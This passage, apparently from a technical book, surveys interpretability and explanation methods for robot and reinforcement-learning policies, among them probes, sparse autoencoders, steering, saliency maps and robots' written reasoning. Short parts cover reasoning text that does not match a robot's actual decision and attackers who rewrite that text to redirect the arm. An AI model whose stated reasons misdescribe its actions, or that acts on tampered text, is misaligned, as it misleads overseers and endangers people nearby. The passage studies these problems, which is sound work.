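In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) applied this whole procedure to a policy trained by trial and error. The policy plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight board. The agent can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network was trained on 250 million moves and contains no explicit model of the game. Earlier researchers had noticed that such agents play better when given extra time before the first move, as if they were thinking ahead.

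Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by their predicted consequences, and acts on the result. They guessed that the agent would do this square by square, using two concepts. One was the direction from which the agent will next step onto a given square, and the other was the direction in which it will next push a box off that square. Each has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. The correct value depends on what the agent does later, so the researchers could label a position only after the agent had finished the level.

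The network suits this guess because each of its three layers keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board and updates them three times per move. A probe for one square needs only 32 × 5 = 160 weights. Bush and colleagues trained their probes on 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000 others. Baseline probes that used the raw board instead of the network's activity did far worse. Adding the activity at the eight neighbouring squares to a probe's input barely helped, so the network seems to store its forecast for a square at that square.

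When the probes' outputs are drawn on the board as arrows, they form connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. In one level, the agent's first route took a box down a corridor that the box would have blocked. Over the next few updates, a longer route that worked replaced it. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five moves, which gave it 15 extra updates, the arrows predicted its later moves more accurately.

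To test whether the agent acts on these routes, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short way and a long way to the same result. Without intervention, the agent takes the short way. They added the direction for "never" to the squares along the short way, and a direction of travel to the square where the long way begins. In the "Agent-Shortcut" levels they tried to redirect the agent's walk, and in the "Box-Shortcut" levels the path of a box. They made 200 levels of each type by rotating and mirroring 25 originals. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long way.

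| Levels solved by the long way (percent) | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-Shortcut, trained probes | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Agent-Shortcut, random probes | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Box-Shortcut, trained probes | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Box-Shortcut, random probes | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

The figures for random probes are averages over five sets whose results varied widely, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points. Some random interventions must have redirected the agent often, so part of the effect may not depend on any concept. But the trained probes did better in all six comparisons, and their results hardly varied between sets. This is strong evidence that the agent's moves depend on an internal route that people can read and edit.

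The evidence that the agent evaluates its routes is weaker, since it consists mainly of examples like the blocked corridor. Bush and colleagues also report that, over the first 50 million moves of training, the agent began to benefit from extra time only once probes could read the routes reliably. This timing is consistent with planning but does not prove that the agent plans.

Some of the study's findings are less encouraging for anyone who wants to predict a robot's next movement. The decoded routes often contain mistakes, more of them about the agent's own steps than about the boxes. Even at the best layer, about a fifth of the Box-Shortcut interventions failed, so the decoded route does not fully determine what happens. Sokoban was also an unusually easy setting, because it has only 64 squares and four directions, and the network's layers have the same layout as the board. In the example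 arm's network, none of the 64 units in a layer corresponds to a place on the workbench. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in another type of network and in a simple version of Pac-Man, and regard it as an open question whether an ordinary agent learns to plan in an ordinary environment.

### Getting a list of features from the network

A probe tests only for concepts that researchers choose in advance, whereas a sparse autoencoder produces a list of candidate concepts on its own. The autoencoder is a small extra network that expresses a layer's activity as a sum of a few entries from a long list. The list has to be long because networks seem to represent more concepts than they have units, by using overlapping combinations of units.

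Jin and colleagues trained such autoencoders on OpenVLA, whose layers have 4,096 units. The autoencoder takes the activity $h$, calculates a strength for each of 32,768 entries, keeps only the strongest (64 on average) and sets the rest to zero. It then tries to rebuild the activity from what is left:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d z + b_d$$

Training reduces the squared difference between $h$ and $\hat h$. Each entry of $z$ is a feature with a fixed direction $d_i$ in the layer's activity. Researchers look at the moments when a feature is strong, name it if those moments have something in common, and then test the name by intervening. To scale feature $i$ by a factor $\alpha$, they add $(\alpha - 1)\,z_i d_i$ to the activity. Setting $\alpha$ to zero silences the feature. The intervention leaves whatever the autoencoder failed to capture unchanged.

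The activity that an autoencoder fails to capture can determine how the robot moves. In a middle layer of OpenVLA, the autoencoder reproduced 99.9 percent of the variation in the activity, but when Jin and colleagues ran the robot on the rebuilt activity, its success rate fell from 68 percent to zero. Small errors can push OpenVLA's output to the wrong one of its 256 discrete values. The simulated arm typically began making near-zero movements and then continued to, because its view no longer changed. π0.5, which outputs continuous movements, kept a success rate of at least 95 percent in the same test. But when Grant and colleagues averaged π0.5's activity over the 50 steps of a planned movement before rebuilding it, success fell from 89.9 to 3.3 percent, although the autoencoder still accounted for more than 95 percent of the variation. A manufacturer who reports that features "explain 99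 percent" of a network has therefore said very little about the robot's behaviour.

A robot's features don come with words that name them, so Jin and colleagues used the robot's movement to interpret them. A program first reduces the path of the robot's hand to the fewest points that, when joined by straight lines, stay close enough to the original path. These points tend to fall at events such as a grasp or a release. The program groups points with similar camera images, hand positions and progress through the task, then ranks the features by how sharply they change at these events. A vision-language model can label each group, for example "approach" or "release".

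The ranking was informative for OpenVLA. Silencing one of the five top-ranked features cut the success rate by 19 points on average, while silencing randomly chosen ones had no effect. In the part of π0.5 that generates movements, silencing almost any highly ranked feature brought success close to zero, whichever ranking the researchers used. This mostly shows that this part of the network is fragile. Silencing a feature also lowered success on an unrelated task about as much as on the task the researchers had used to pick it (17.3 and 17.8 points for OpenVLA). The features probably correspond to movements common to all tasks, such as reaching and grasping, so a label taken from one task would be misleading.

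A further control shows that disturbance alone can produce part of an effect. Jin and colleagues compared a moderate weakening of a selected feature in π0.5 with equally large changes in directions not taken from the autoencoder. Weakening the feature reduced success from 99 to 77 percent, while changing a direction found by principal component analysis reduced it to 79.5 percent and changing a random direction reduced it to 89 percent. The feature mattered more than the random direction, but the random change still produced a drop nearly half as large.

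### Steering a robot from the inside

Activation steering is the same kind of intervention for a different purpose: an engineer edits the activity to make the robot behave as wanted. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, made the first attempt on large robot models. These models start out as vision-language models and keep their vocabulary, which offers a way around the missing words. Part of each layer adds up fixed vectors $v_i$, each with a weight $f_i(x)$ that depends on the input:

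$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i$$

Each vector raises the probability of certain words, so a researcher can list the words whose probability it raises most and pick out vectors whose lists contain, say, "slow" and "slowly". To steer the robot's behavior, the researcher sets the weights of a handful of these vectors to a constant while the robot works.

In simulation, Häon and colleagues compared groups of "fast" and "slow" vectors in OpenVLA on ten household tasks, with ten runs per task and setting. On average, the robot's hand moved 27.73 percent further per step with the fast vectors, though the effect ranged from negligible to large depending on the setting. On a real UR5, an industrial arm, they used a version of the model π0 that they had trained on 75 demonstrations of putting a toy penguin into a basket. A third of the demonstrations followed a low path, a third a medium path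 and a third a high path, but the instruction never mentioned height. Over ten runs, steering with six "low" vectors produced the lowest paths, while steering with six "high" vectors made little difference. Adding the word "low" or "high" to the instruction had a weaker effect than steering.

The speed test on the same arm gave similar results, with an effect for "slow" and little for "fast". But the arm followed only the unsteered version, while the software calculated what each steered version would do next. The test therefore covered single predicted steps and didn't show how a slowed arm gets through a whole task. Häon and colleagues warn that a group of vectors can mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck", and that a vector's meaning can shift between models, between tasks and over time.

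Jin and colleagues later tried the method on the arm from their trial with red and yellow chips. They told the arm only to approach the chips and strengthened six vectors for one colour. The arm did not consistently go to chips of that colour, and the results overlapped with those for random vectors. Their own features affected how close the arm came to the requested chips, but did not reliably control which colour it approached.

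The researchers had more success changing how high a simulated robot lifts a bowl. Strengthening either of two features in π0.5 by half raised the lift by 6 to 7 centimetres, and every run still succeeded, but one of the two features came from the random comparison group. In follow-up trials with two other features, one raised the lift by less than a centimetre and the other raised it no more than a random feature did. People can evidently adjust a robot's movements by changing features inside its network, but choosing the right feature and strength is still largely trial and error.

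Grant and colleagues got stronger results by replacing the activity entirely. When they copied activity from one task into the movement-generating part of π0.5 during another, the simulated robot followed the path of the copied task in 99.6 percent of 1,968 episodes. A real arm followed the copied task in 26 of 26 runs when they copied in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. It never did so without the copying, and did so in one of 48 runs when they made a random change of the same size instead. The effect is much weaker in some other models, and its size depends on how it is measured. For GR00T N1.5, it was 57 percent when the researchers compared commanded actions and 6.7 percent when they compared hand speed.

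Control may be patchy partly because each feature has a single direction, which can only represent more or less of something. The position of a robot's hand has three dimensions, and a sparse autoencoder tends to split it into many features that each cover one region. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) replaces each feature's single strength $z_i$ with a block of three numbers that switch on and off together. One block tracked the position of the hand, which the model does not get as an input and has to work out from the joint angles.

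The researchers asked a real robot to put one object into a basket and edited its network so that it would take another, such as a banana instead of an apple. When they edited between one and four blocks (2.3 on average), the robot went for the substitute in all 60 trials and got it into the basket in 93.3 percent. With ordinary sparse features trained on the same data, it went for the substitute in 88.3 percent of trials and got it into the basket in 75.0 percent. The block results are the best so far for redirecting a real robot by editing a few features, but they cover only which of two objects the robot picks up. Edits to where the network locates an object worked on predicted movements, but the researchers did not test them on a moving robot. When the edit changed what the network saw, ordinary features carried over to new scenes better than blocks did.

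The same study used a feature to trace a behavior to its training data. One block in π0.5 became active when the robot had missed a grasp and was about to try again. The researchers searched a large collection of human demonstrations for moments that activated it, then retrained the model without learning from those moments, which made up about 1.4 percent of the data. They tested the behavior by closing the gripper by hand before it had reached the object. The original model reopened it after about 3 seconds on average and the retrained one after about 13, according to the paper's table, which covers 15 trials. The paper's text gives 1.9 and 14.3 seconds for five trials. In an ordinary pick-and-place test, the robot with the retrained model succeeded every time.

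Developers could use this method to find and remove the demonstrations that cause a dangerous behavior, such as reaching across a person's arm. The experiment also gives reason to worry about relying on success rates, because the robot scored perfectly on a test even though it had largely lost its ability to recover promptly from a mistake.

### From imitation to reinforcement learning

The evidence about robots trained with reinforcement learning is indirect. The robot policies in these experiments learned by imitating demonstrations, and the Sokoban agent, which was trained with reinforcement learning, is not a robot.

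The methods should carry over, because probes and autoencoders need only a record of the network's activity, however the network was trained. *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies* (2026), for example, is a case study of a policy that makes a simulated two-legged cheetah run. Steering by words is an exception, because the example arm's policy has never had a vocabulary from which to label its vectors.

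The findings are less likely to apply to policies trained by reinforcement learning. π0.5 ties its movements to fixed coordinates, perhaps because it learned by copying a limited set of demonstrations. An arm that practised with a new goal in every episode would have benefited less from doing this. Reinforcement learning could also produce representations that imitation does not, as it did in Sokoban.

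Refining an imitating model with reinforcement learning changes the inside of the network. *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that some of the changes to the movement-generating part encode whether a task succeeds. *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive* (2026) followed vision-language models, which don't control robots, through 11 stages of such training. The information that probes could read from the image-processing part hardly changed, but the language layers changed quickly and substantially. A probe for "person in view" might therefore still work after this training, while a probe for "detour planned" might not. Engineers have to repeat the whole procedure on the final network in either case, because the policy may use the information differently even if a probe's score is unchanged.

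### How an inspection can mislead

Probes test only for concepts the researcher has chosen. Bush and colleagues found routes because they had guessed that the agent would represent squares and directions, and their probes would have missed a policy that relied on something nobody had guessed. Engineers who inspect a robot will probe for hands and heads because those are what they worry about, but the rule that causes an accident may depend on the colour of a sleeve or the position of a shadow.

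Autoencoders reduce this dependence, but the lists they produce are incomplete and partly accidental. When Jin and colleagues trained an autoencoder again from a different random start, at most two of the five top-ranked features reappeared. The block that signalled recovery from a missed grasp was active in 56 of 81 such moments that the researchers had labelled by hand. It never raised a false alarm in the 25 successful grasps, but it missed nearly a third of what it seemed to stand for. If a feature called "person close" had the same record, an engineer who inspected only that feature would overlook many of the moments that matter most. (This is also a limitation for alarms built on internal activity, such as those in *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) and *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026).)

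Labels for movements are a further weak point. Jin and colleagues' program detects events from the path of the hand, so it can't detect an object slipping in the grip or the robot switching to a different object on the same path. Detecting these events matters for the safety of people nearby, because a robot may move the same way whether it holds a knife or a spoon.

The most serious limitation is that these results are all averages over situations that somebody tried. Grant and colleagues calculate that 26 successes in 26 runs, for one pair of tasks on one table, are compatible with a true success rate as low as 87 percent. More runs would narrow the range for that table, but they would not show what the network does when a second person leans in, because the same units can play a different part there. Even the example arm's small network can have an enormous number of regions with different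 formulas, and an intervention tests only the few that the robot passes through.

### What an assessor can accept

A manufacturer may submit probes and interventions as evidence that its arm responds to people and not merely to motion. An assessor can give this evidence some weight if the engineers wrote down their predictions beforehand, tested in scenes that they had not used to train the probes, and included people sitting still. Random pushes to the network's activations must be as large as the targeted ones. The robot must carry out the movements that result from the interventions in full, in simulation or behind a fence, because predicted steps are not enough. The report should list the concepts that the engineers dropped and the interventions that failed. All the evidence must concern the exact version of the network that will run on the robot.

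A manufacturer who meets these conditions can claim that, in scenes like those tested, the arm's detours depend on a representation of a person. This is more informative than a success rate, which doesn't distinguish the two policies. It gives reason to expect that the arm will also go around a seated person in a slightly different scene, and it helps the manufacturer decide which scenes still need testing. It doesn't justify claiming that the arm will never hit anyone or estimating how often it will.

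Steering is not a safety function either. A "slow" vector lowers the example arm's average speed but sets no maximum, whereas the arm's planner enforces a limit on joint speed whatever the network outputs. Most current work on steering has other aims. *RoboIRS* (2026), for instance, uses it to restore a policy's performance when a task changes. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a limit, with a controller that makes the smallest edit needed to keep a probe's reading within a chosen range. But the arm's actual speed can differ from that reading. Editing a network can also create a hazard. Jin and colleagues restricted the strength of their edits on the real arm because strong ones can cause large, sudden movements that endanger people nearby.

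Inspection is most useful for finding faults, because a single well-controlled experiment can show that a policy relies on the wrong cue, while showing that it always relies on the right one would require examining every situation. In all 50 trials with copied activity, Grant and colleagues' arm reached for where an object had been. An assessor who sees such a result for a robot's model has good reason to ask for tests with every object moved, and to refuse approval until the results are in.

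## Explaining single actions to engineers and bystanders

The example arm is swinging towards its goal posture when the person at the bench reaches for a wrench. The arm halts a few centimetres from the person's fingers, waits a second and continues. The person wants to know why it stopped, and an engineer wants to know whether it will stop the next time someone reaches near it.

A post-hoc explanation is quicker than a probe, which needs thousands of labelled moments before it is useful. A separate method produces the explanation of an action after training, often from only the policy's inputs and outputs.

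To explain why the arm stopped, someone first has to find out whether the policy or the safety shield stopped it. If the shield did, the reason is in its code, which people can read, and any account of why the policy "chose" to stop would be false. If the shield did not intervene, the policy's six outputs may all have been close to zero, which set the arm's next target to its current posture.

### Five accounts of one halt

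A saliency map scores each part of the input by how much it affected the action. One way to make such a map is to disturb one part at a time and record how far the output moves:

$$S_i = \lVert \pi(s) - \pi(s^{(i)}) \rVert$$

Here $s^{(i)}$ is the state with part $i$ blurred or replaced by a typical value. For an arm with a camera, the parts are patches of the image, and their scores form a heat map. The example arm has no image, so its thirty scores form a list. The position of the right wrist might come first and the speed of the second joint next.

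A counterfactual is the smallest change to the situation that would have led to another action. For the halt, that change might be a wrist 9 centimetres further away, which would have let the arm keep moving. Anyone with the policy can check this by running it on the altered inputs. But other changes, such as a slightly different goal angle for the third joint, may have the same effect, and the search returns whichever is smallest by the chosen measure of distance. Retzlaff, Das and colleagues (2024) add in *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* that a counterfactual covers little of a complex model's behaviour, so people need many to understand the whole.

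Reward decomposition splits the expected reward into the parts of the reward function:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

The example arm's reward has only one part, the −1 for each step, so its decomposition could never mention the person. Suppose that engineers had added a penalty of 100 for a collision and trained a separate critic for each part. At the moment of the halt, the critics might give these (invented) estimates:

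| Action | Time | Collision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep moving | −9.6 | −12.0 | −21.6 |
| Halt | −11.4 | −0.3 | −11.7 |

Halting takes about two extra steps but avoids a 12 percent risk of hitting the person, so it scores 9.9 points higher. This is the only one of the five accounts that includes a trade-off, and an engineer could use it to see how urgent the task would have to be to outweigh the risk. However, the figures come from the critics, while the policy chooses the action, so they may not explain its choice. In CoinRun, the policy and the critic had learned different substitutes for the coin.

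A behaviour summary shows the engineer a selection of clips of the robot instead of a single halt. The HIGHLIGHTS method picks moments when the choice of action makes a large difference to the expected reward. After watching twenty clips, the engineer may notice that the arm halts whenever a hand crosses the middle of the bench, whether or not the hand is close to the arm.

Finally, a language model can write a sentence such as "The arm stopped because your hand was in its way". *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to base such sentences on the policy's behaviour. The researchers first train a decision tree, a branching list of yes-or-no questions, to imitate the policy. They let both the policy and the tree act, so that the training data include situations the tree's mistakes lead to. To explain an action, they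 extract the answers that lead to that action in the tree, and a language model turns them into prose. The method needs named inputs, like the example arm's thirty numbers, rather than a camera image. Zhang and colleagues expect it to work better for statements like "the robot went to the kitchen" than for explanations of joint speeds.

### Whether the account is true

Each of these accounts can be convincing and wrong. A faithful explanation names what caused the action, and reinforcement learning researchers long assumed that saliency maps did this. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims about an agent's behaviour that relied on such maps. Forty of the claims tried to explain what the agent had learned. Only three of the claims came with any further evidence. Some could not be tested, such as the claim that an agent had seen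 a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

Atrey and colleagues restated claims based on saliency maps as testable hypotheses of the form "these objects are salient, so the agent has learned this concept, which leads to this behaviour." They then changed the objects inside the game instead of blurring patches of the screen. Blurring produces an image that the game could never show, and a network's response to such an image may reveal little about normal play.

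Atrey and colleagues first tested Breakout, in which a player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Good players open a tunnel through the wall so that the ball can destroy the bricks from behind. The saliency maps were bright around the tunnel, and people had concluded that agents learn to aim at it. The researchers shifted the wall sideways, tunnel included. The bright area faded when the wall moved left and grew stronger when it moved right, instead of simply moving with the tunnel. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the pattern.

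In Amidar, a maze game with enemies, saliency maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's own figure. The researchers froze the score, counted it down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. The agent played worse, by amounts that depended on the change, but the maps hardly differed. An engineer with only the maps could not have told harmless changes from damaging ones.

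The last test, which most resembles the case of the reaching hand, checked an impression from watching the saliency maps that enemies light up as they approach the player. Over 1,000 frames, distance and saliency were only weakly correlated, and the sign of the correlation was not the same for all five enemies. When the researchers moved enemies closer or further away, the correlation nearly disappeared (between −0.06 and 0.04). An engineer who thinks the wrist lights up as it nears the arm should likewise measure the effect before believing it.

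These experiments used two games and agents trained with a single algorithm. The maps may still show accurately which pixels affect an agent's actions, and a policy could recognise tunnels yet treat those on the left differently. The experiments contradicted the concepts, such as "aiming", that people read into the bright pixels. Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are good for suggesting hypotheses but cannot confirm them.

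Later researchers have built more systematic tests. Xiong and colleagues published a benchmark in 2024 that, according to Saulières, scores methods of this type on fidelity, stability and computing time. Wäldchen and colleagues (2022) had an agent play Connect Four seeing only the squares that a method had marked as important, and counted how often it won. But only 55 of the 238 works on explainable reinforcement learning in Saulières's survey compare their explanations with those of another method. Most methods that score parts of the input still produce saliency maps.

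A decision tree that imitates a policy raises a different problem, because the explanation describes the tree rather than the policy. Even if the two agree in 95 percent of situations, the halt may be among the other 5 percent, or the tree may output a halt for a different reason than the policy did. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that no post-hoc method is guaranteed to describe the real decision process, and argue that an explanation only has to be faithful enough for its purpose.

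Their experiments show how a fluent explanation can be wrong. They wrote the agents' strategies by hand, so they knew the true reasons for each move. In a simulated search for victims, one strategy was to clear rubble at once, and another was to explore every room first. They picked 20 moments when the agent was exploring but both strategies would have led to the same move. GPT-4 named the right strategy in 90 percent of these cases when it had the tree's output, but in none when it had only examples of the agent's behaviour, because it assumed that the agent was clearing rubble as a sensible rescuer would. A language model that explains why the arm stopped will tend to write that the arm was avoiding the hand, since a sensible robot would do that.

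### Robots that write down their reasons

Some vision-language-action models generate a few sentences of text before generating a movement, for example that the stove is on the right and that the next step is to turn its knob. The model then uses this text as an input when it generates the movement, so the text might be a better guide to the movement's cause than a post-hoc explanation.

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) separate two properties of the text a model writes to explain its actions. The text is functional if writing it improves the robot's performance, and faithful if it reflects how the model selects the action. To test whether the two properties occur together, they used 200 scenes from Alpamayo, a family of driving models, to compare a version trained on demonstrations with one refined by reinforcement learning.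 An annotator judged whether each version's text fitted the scene. The refined version often planned a better path even when its text was unchanged or worse, and the link between the quality of the text and the quality of the driving was weak and inconclusive.

A stricter test is to overwrite the text and see whether the robot's movements change to match. Trinh, Azam and colleagues did this in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026), using the model from *DeepThinkVLA* (2025), which writes new text before every ten movements. They used ten simulated tasks that all start from the same table, so the robot has only words to identify the task. In some runs they replaced the object names in the instruction, and in others they replaced the names in the robot's own text. They ran 600 attempts for each combination.

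| Instruction | Robot's written reasoning | Success compared with unaltered runs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Object names replaced | 20.8 points lower |
| Object names replaced | Written by the robot from the wrong instruction | 85.8 points lower |
| Object names replaced | Correct text inserted | 38.0 points lower |

Inserting the correct text recovered 47.8 points, so the text influences the movement. But the robot also uses the instruction directly, and more than the researchers expected. They had predicted that correct text would bring success to within 5 to 15 points of normal, but the remaining gap was 38 points. Models differ in how much they rely on the text and the instruction. Trinh and colleagues cite an experiment in which another robot model, GraspVLA, followed its own text in 94.2 percent of trials and a conflicting instruction in none.

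The result holds for tasks where only language identifies which object to choose. Wrong text harmed performance less in three other sets of tasks, where the scene does more to determine the right action. A hand in front of the arm is part of the scene, so a robot that writes "a hand is close, so I will wait" might halt because of the camera image, regardless of what it wrote.

How developers train the model also matters. According to *DeepThinkVLA*, a model that had learned to write reasons only by imitation lost 32.0 points when the researchers changed how the robot's actions took effect, about the same as the 31.6 points lost by a model that wrote no reasons. The paper recommends reinforcement learning that rewards the text and the movement together when the task succeeds.

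*Do What You Say* (2025) uses the term "embodied chain-of-thought faithfulness gap" for a mismatch between a written plan and what the robot physically does. Foutter and colleagues argue that closing this gap isn't enough, because a text can match the movement and still misdescribe the scene or contradict itself. They trained a second model, Pinocchio, to check five links: from image to description, from description to justification, from justification to decision, and from both the justification and the decision to the movement. If $R(u,v)$ is 1 when $v$ is consistent with $u$ and 0 otherwise, the whole text passes only if

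$$\mathcal{F} = \prod_{(u,v)} R(u,v) = 1.$$

Using Pinocchio's scores as a reward made the driving model's text 4 and 18 percent more faithful than two other kinds of training did. The model also responded 1.6 times as well as a leading model to edited images of rare situations, for instance by driving straight on when a fallen tree was edited out of the road. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that every faithful text would pass their check, but so would a consistent story from a model that computes its movements some other way.

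Text that steers a robot also creates a new hazard, because anyone who can change the text before the robot acts on it can redirect the arm without tampering with the camera or the instruction. Trinh and colleagues point out that the same property lets an operator correct the robot and an attacker misuse it.

### Better predictions and higher trust

A faithful explanation can still be useless to the person who receives it. Saulières found user studies in only 55 of the 238 works. Two studies from 2025 show what explanations can do for people and why the choice of measure matters.

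Zhang and colleagues showed 29 university students an agent in the simulated search. The students predicted its next move, read an explanation and predicted again. With explanations based on the decision tree, the odds of a correct prediction were 4.0 times as high as with no explanation, which would take someone who is right half the time unaided to 80 percent. The odds were 14.2 times as high as with explanations a language model wrote from examples of behaviour, and 18.1 times as high as with the tree's answers in fixed phrases. The students predicted about as well with the tree-based explanations as with a human expert's.

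If the three ratios are comparable, the students did worse with either of the poorer explanations than with none. Engineers may therefore be wrong to assume that adding an explanation to a robot can't do any harm.

The students liked the explanations from behaviour examples about as much as those from the tree, although the tree explanations were far better for prediction. Some said in interviews that an explanation didn't fit what the agent was doing, but that they had preferred it or liked it equally because it could have been true of another agent. The students also couldn't reliably spot invented facts.

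*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) tested counterfactual explanations shown as pictures. The researchers used a world model, which is a network that predicts what will happen after an action, and trained a second one to run backwards. The second model generates a picture of the situation in which the agent would have taken the action the user wanted. In an online study, 70 people watched a virtual robot fail to make coffee because the researchers had moved, removed or blocked something. All participants saw a video and four snapshots, and for 37 of them each snapshot came with a picture of what the agent had expected.

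On average, 65 percent of the answers from the group that saw the pictures named the right object and the right change, against 27 percent in the other group. Guessing would have been right about 6 percent of the time. The pictures helped most when the researchers had moved an essential object (86 against 33 percent) and least when they had removed an unimportant one (27 against 3 percent). Both groups took the same time to answer.

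Singh and colleagues deliberately trained brittle agents, each in a single unchanging kitchen, so a picture of what an agent expected was nearly a picture of its kitchen. An arm trained on varied scenes has no single expected scene to show. They also did not study whether people could use the pictures to make the robot succeed.

Participants who saw the pictures also reported more satisfaction and more trust, even though the agent had failed in all four scenarios. People can reasonably value a robot whose faults they understand, but if that trust leads someone to put a hand closer to the arm, the explanation has increased the risk of injury.

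In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) recommend measuring what people do with an explanation. Satisfaction ratings record opinions, vary with the wording of the questions, and can be high even among people who confidently misunderstand the robot. The proposed measures include whether people can predict the agent's next action, pick its goal from a list, or identify a change that would have altered its action. When people and robots work together, researchers can measure how much work they complete and how often they get in each other's way. Every study should include a group that receives no explanations.

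Not all of these measures suit the example arm. It chooses six numbers every 200 milliseconds, so asking participants to predict the next six would be pointless. It would be better to ask whether the arm will stop before it reaches a given hand. The test would need to include cases in which it doesn't stop, or participants could score full marks by always answering yes.

### The engineer and the investigator

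Retzlaff and colleagues find that explanations have to meet different needs at each stage of a robot's life cycle. Developers can use long, exhaustive explanations, while the experts who decide on deployment need a summary of the learned behaviour in their own terms.

An engineer debugging a policy has time to ask follow-up questions. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) describes a tool for this. The user specifies how a clip should begin and end and what should hold in between, and the software translates this into temporal logic and searches recorded behaviour for matches. For the arm, an engineer could ask for every clip that starts with a person's wrist within 20 centimetres of it and in which the arm never slows down.

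Amitai and colleagues planted a fault in a simulated car that made it chase other cars when it was in a certain lane and position. Thirteen graduate students had to find the trigger. Eight requested clips, and five saw a fixed selection from HIGHLIGHTS. Four of the eight and one of the five identified the trigger exactly. Six of the eight revised their first hypothesis, and none of them ended up with a worse one. Students with the fixed selection often gave up a correct hypothesis because the selection lacked the clips that would have confirmed it. The groups were tiny and an author sat next to every participant, but the advantage of requesting clips is plausible. Unlike the other explanations, clips show what the policy did, with nothing invented. But they don't show why the policy did it, or anything the robot has not yet done.

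In *xSRL*, Shefin, Le and colleagues (2025) make a bolder claim, that explanation produces safety. Their software trains two critics for a finished policy, one to estimate progress on the task and one to estimate the risk of breaking a safety rule. It groups similar situations and draws a graph of how the agent moves between the groups, labelled with both estimates. Developers look for risky groups, attack the agent there by forcing bad actions on it, and patch the weaknesses they find. The researchers tested this on simulated agents trained to reach a goal without hitting obstacles, using soft actor-critic, the example arm's algorithm. Attacks at a rate of 50 percent cut one agent's safety by about 72 percent, and the best patch prevented nearly all of that loss.

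The patch, however, is a safety shield, which replaces the agent's action with one from a separate safety policy whenever the risk critic's estimate exceeds a threshold. The shield works even if nobody looks at the graph. To show that the explanation made the agent safer, the researchers would have needed to give some developers the graph and others only the shield and the test results, then compare the repaired agents. In their user studies, 270 people instead answered questions about agents that the researchers had already attacked and patched.

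Even as an explanation, the graph was only partly successful. It predicted 63 percent of the actions of an undisturbed agent and between 32 and 43 percent of those of attacked or patched agents. The paper's introduction puts the error in the risk estimates below 33.5 percent, but its results show an error that low for only one of five agents. The errors for the other four range from 43 to 63 percent. People answered 60 percent of the questions about unsafe agents correctly, both with the new graph and with an older one that had no risk estimates. For patched agents, they answered 77 percent correctly with the new graph and 74 percent with the old one. For the best patch, 70 percent of people correctly identified the safer of two agents with the new graph, compared with 83 percent with the old one. They had also watched videos of the agent failing without a patch and succeeding with one.

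A narrower version of the claim is still useful. Developers can use a risk estimate for each situation to decide where to attack an agent first, then repair any weakness they find there. The safety then comes from the repair and the tests that confirm it.

An investigator who arrives after someone has been hurt can't ask for more clips of the accident. The investigator needs the exact version of the network and its inputs from the seconds before, which an incident recorder must have stored. An accident is also a sequence of actions. The arm may have hit a hand because of a turn it took two seconds earlier, when the hand was still far away. Saulières counted 90 works that explain single actions, 176 that explain whole policies, and only 13 that explain a particular sequence.

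A manufacturer that chooses the explanation method could pick whichever account of an action looks better. For example, a saliency map may rank the wrist first while the smallest counterfactual changes a goal angle. Agreeing on the method and its settings before the robot enters service would prevent this. So would requiring the investigator to rerun the policy to check every counterfactual.

### Half a second to understand the arm

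At full speed, the example arm can cover a metre in half a second. A person reads about two words in that time and needs roughly half of it to begin to react. Retzlaff and colleagues ask that explanations to end-users be fast, concise and unobtrusive, but even a short sentence comes too late for someone whose hand is already on the bench. The information has to be in the movement itself or in a signal that people grasp without thinking.

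Roboticists call a movement legible if a watcher can tell early on where it is going. Suppose there is one tray on the left of the bench and another on the right. The watcher's confidence in a goal $G$, after seeing the path $\xi$ so far, follows Bayes' rule:

$$P(G \mid \xi) = \frac{P(\xi \mid G)\,P(G)}{\sum_{G'} P(\xi \mid G')\,P(G')}$$

If the arm first moves up the middle, both trays remain equally likely, and the person learns which one it is reaching for only at the end. If it starts by swinging wide to the left, and it is nine times as likely to do so when reaching for the left tray as when reaching for the right, the person can immediately be 90 percent sure that it is reaching for the left tray.

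The wide swing takes longer, and the example arm loses a point for every step, so training will remove any detour whose only benefit is that people understand it. Engineers would have to reward legibility separately or leave the route to a conventional planner. They would also have to make sure an exaggerated swing to the left doesn't hit anyone standing there.

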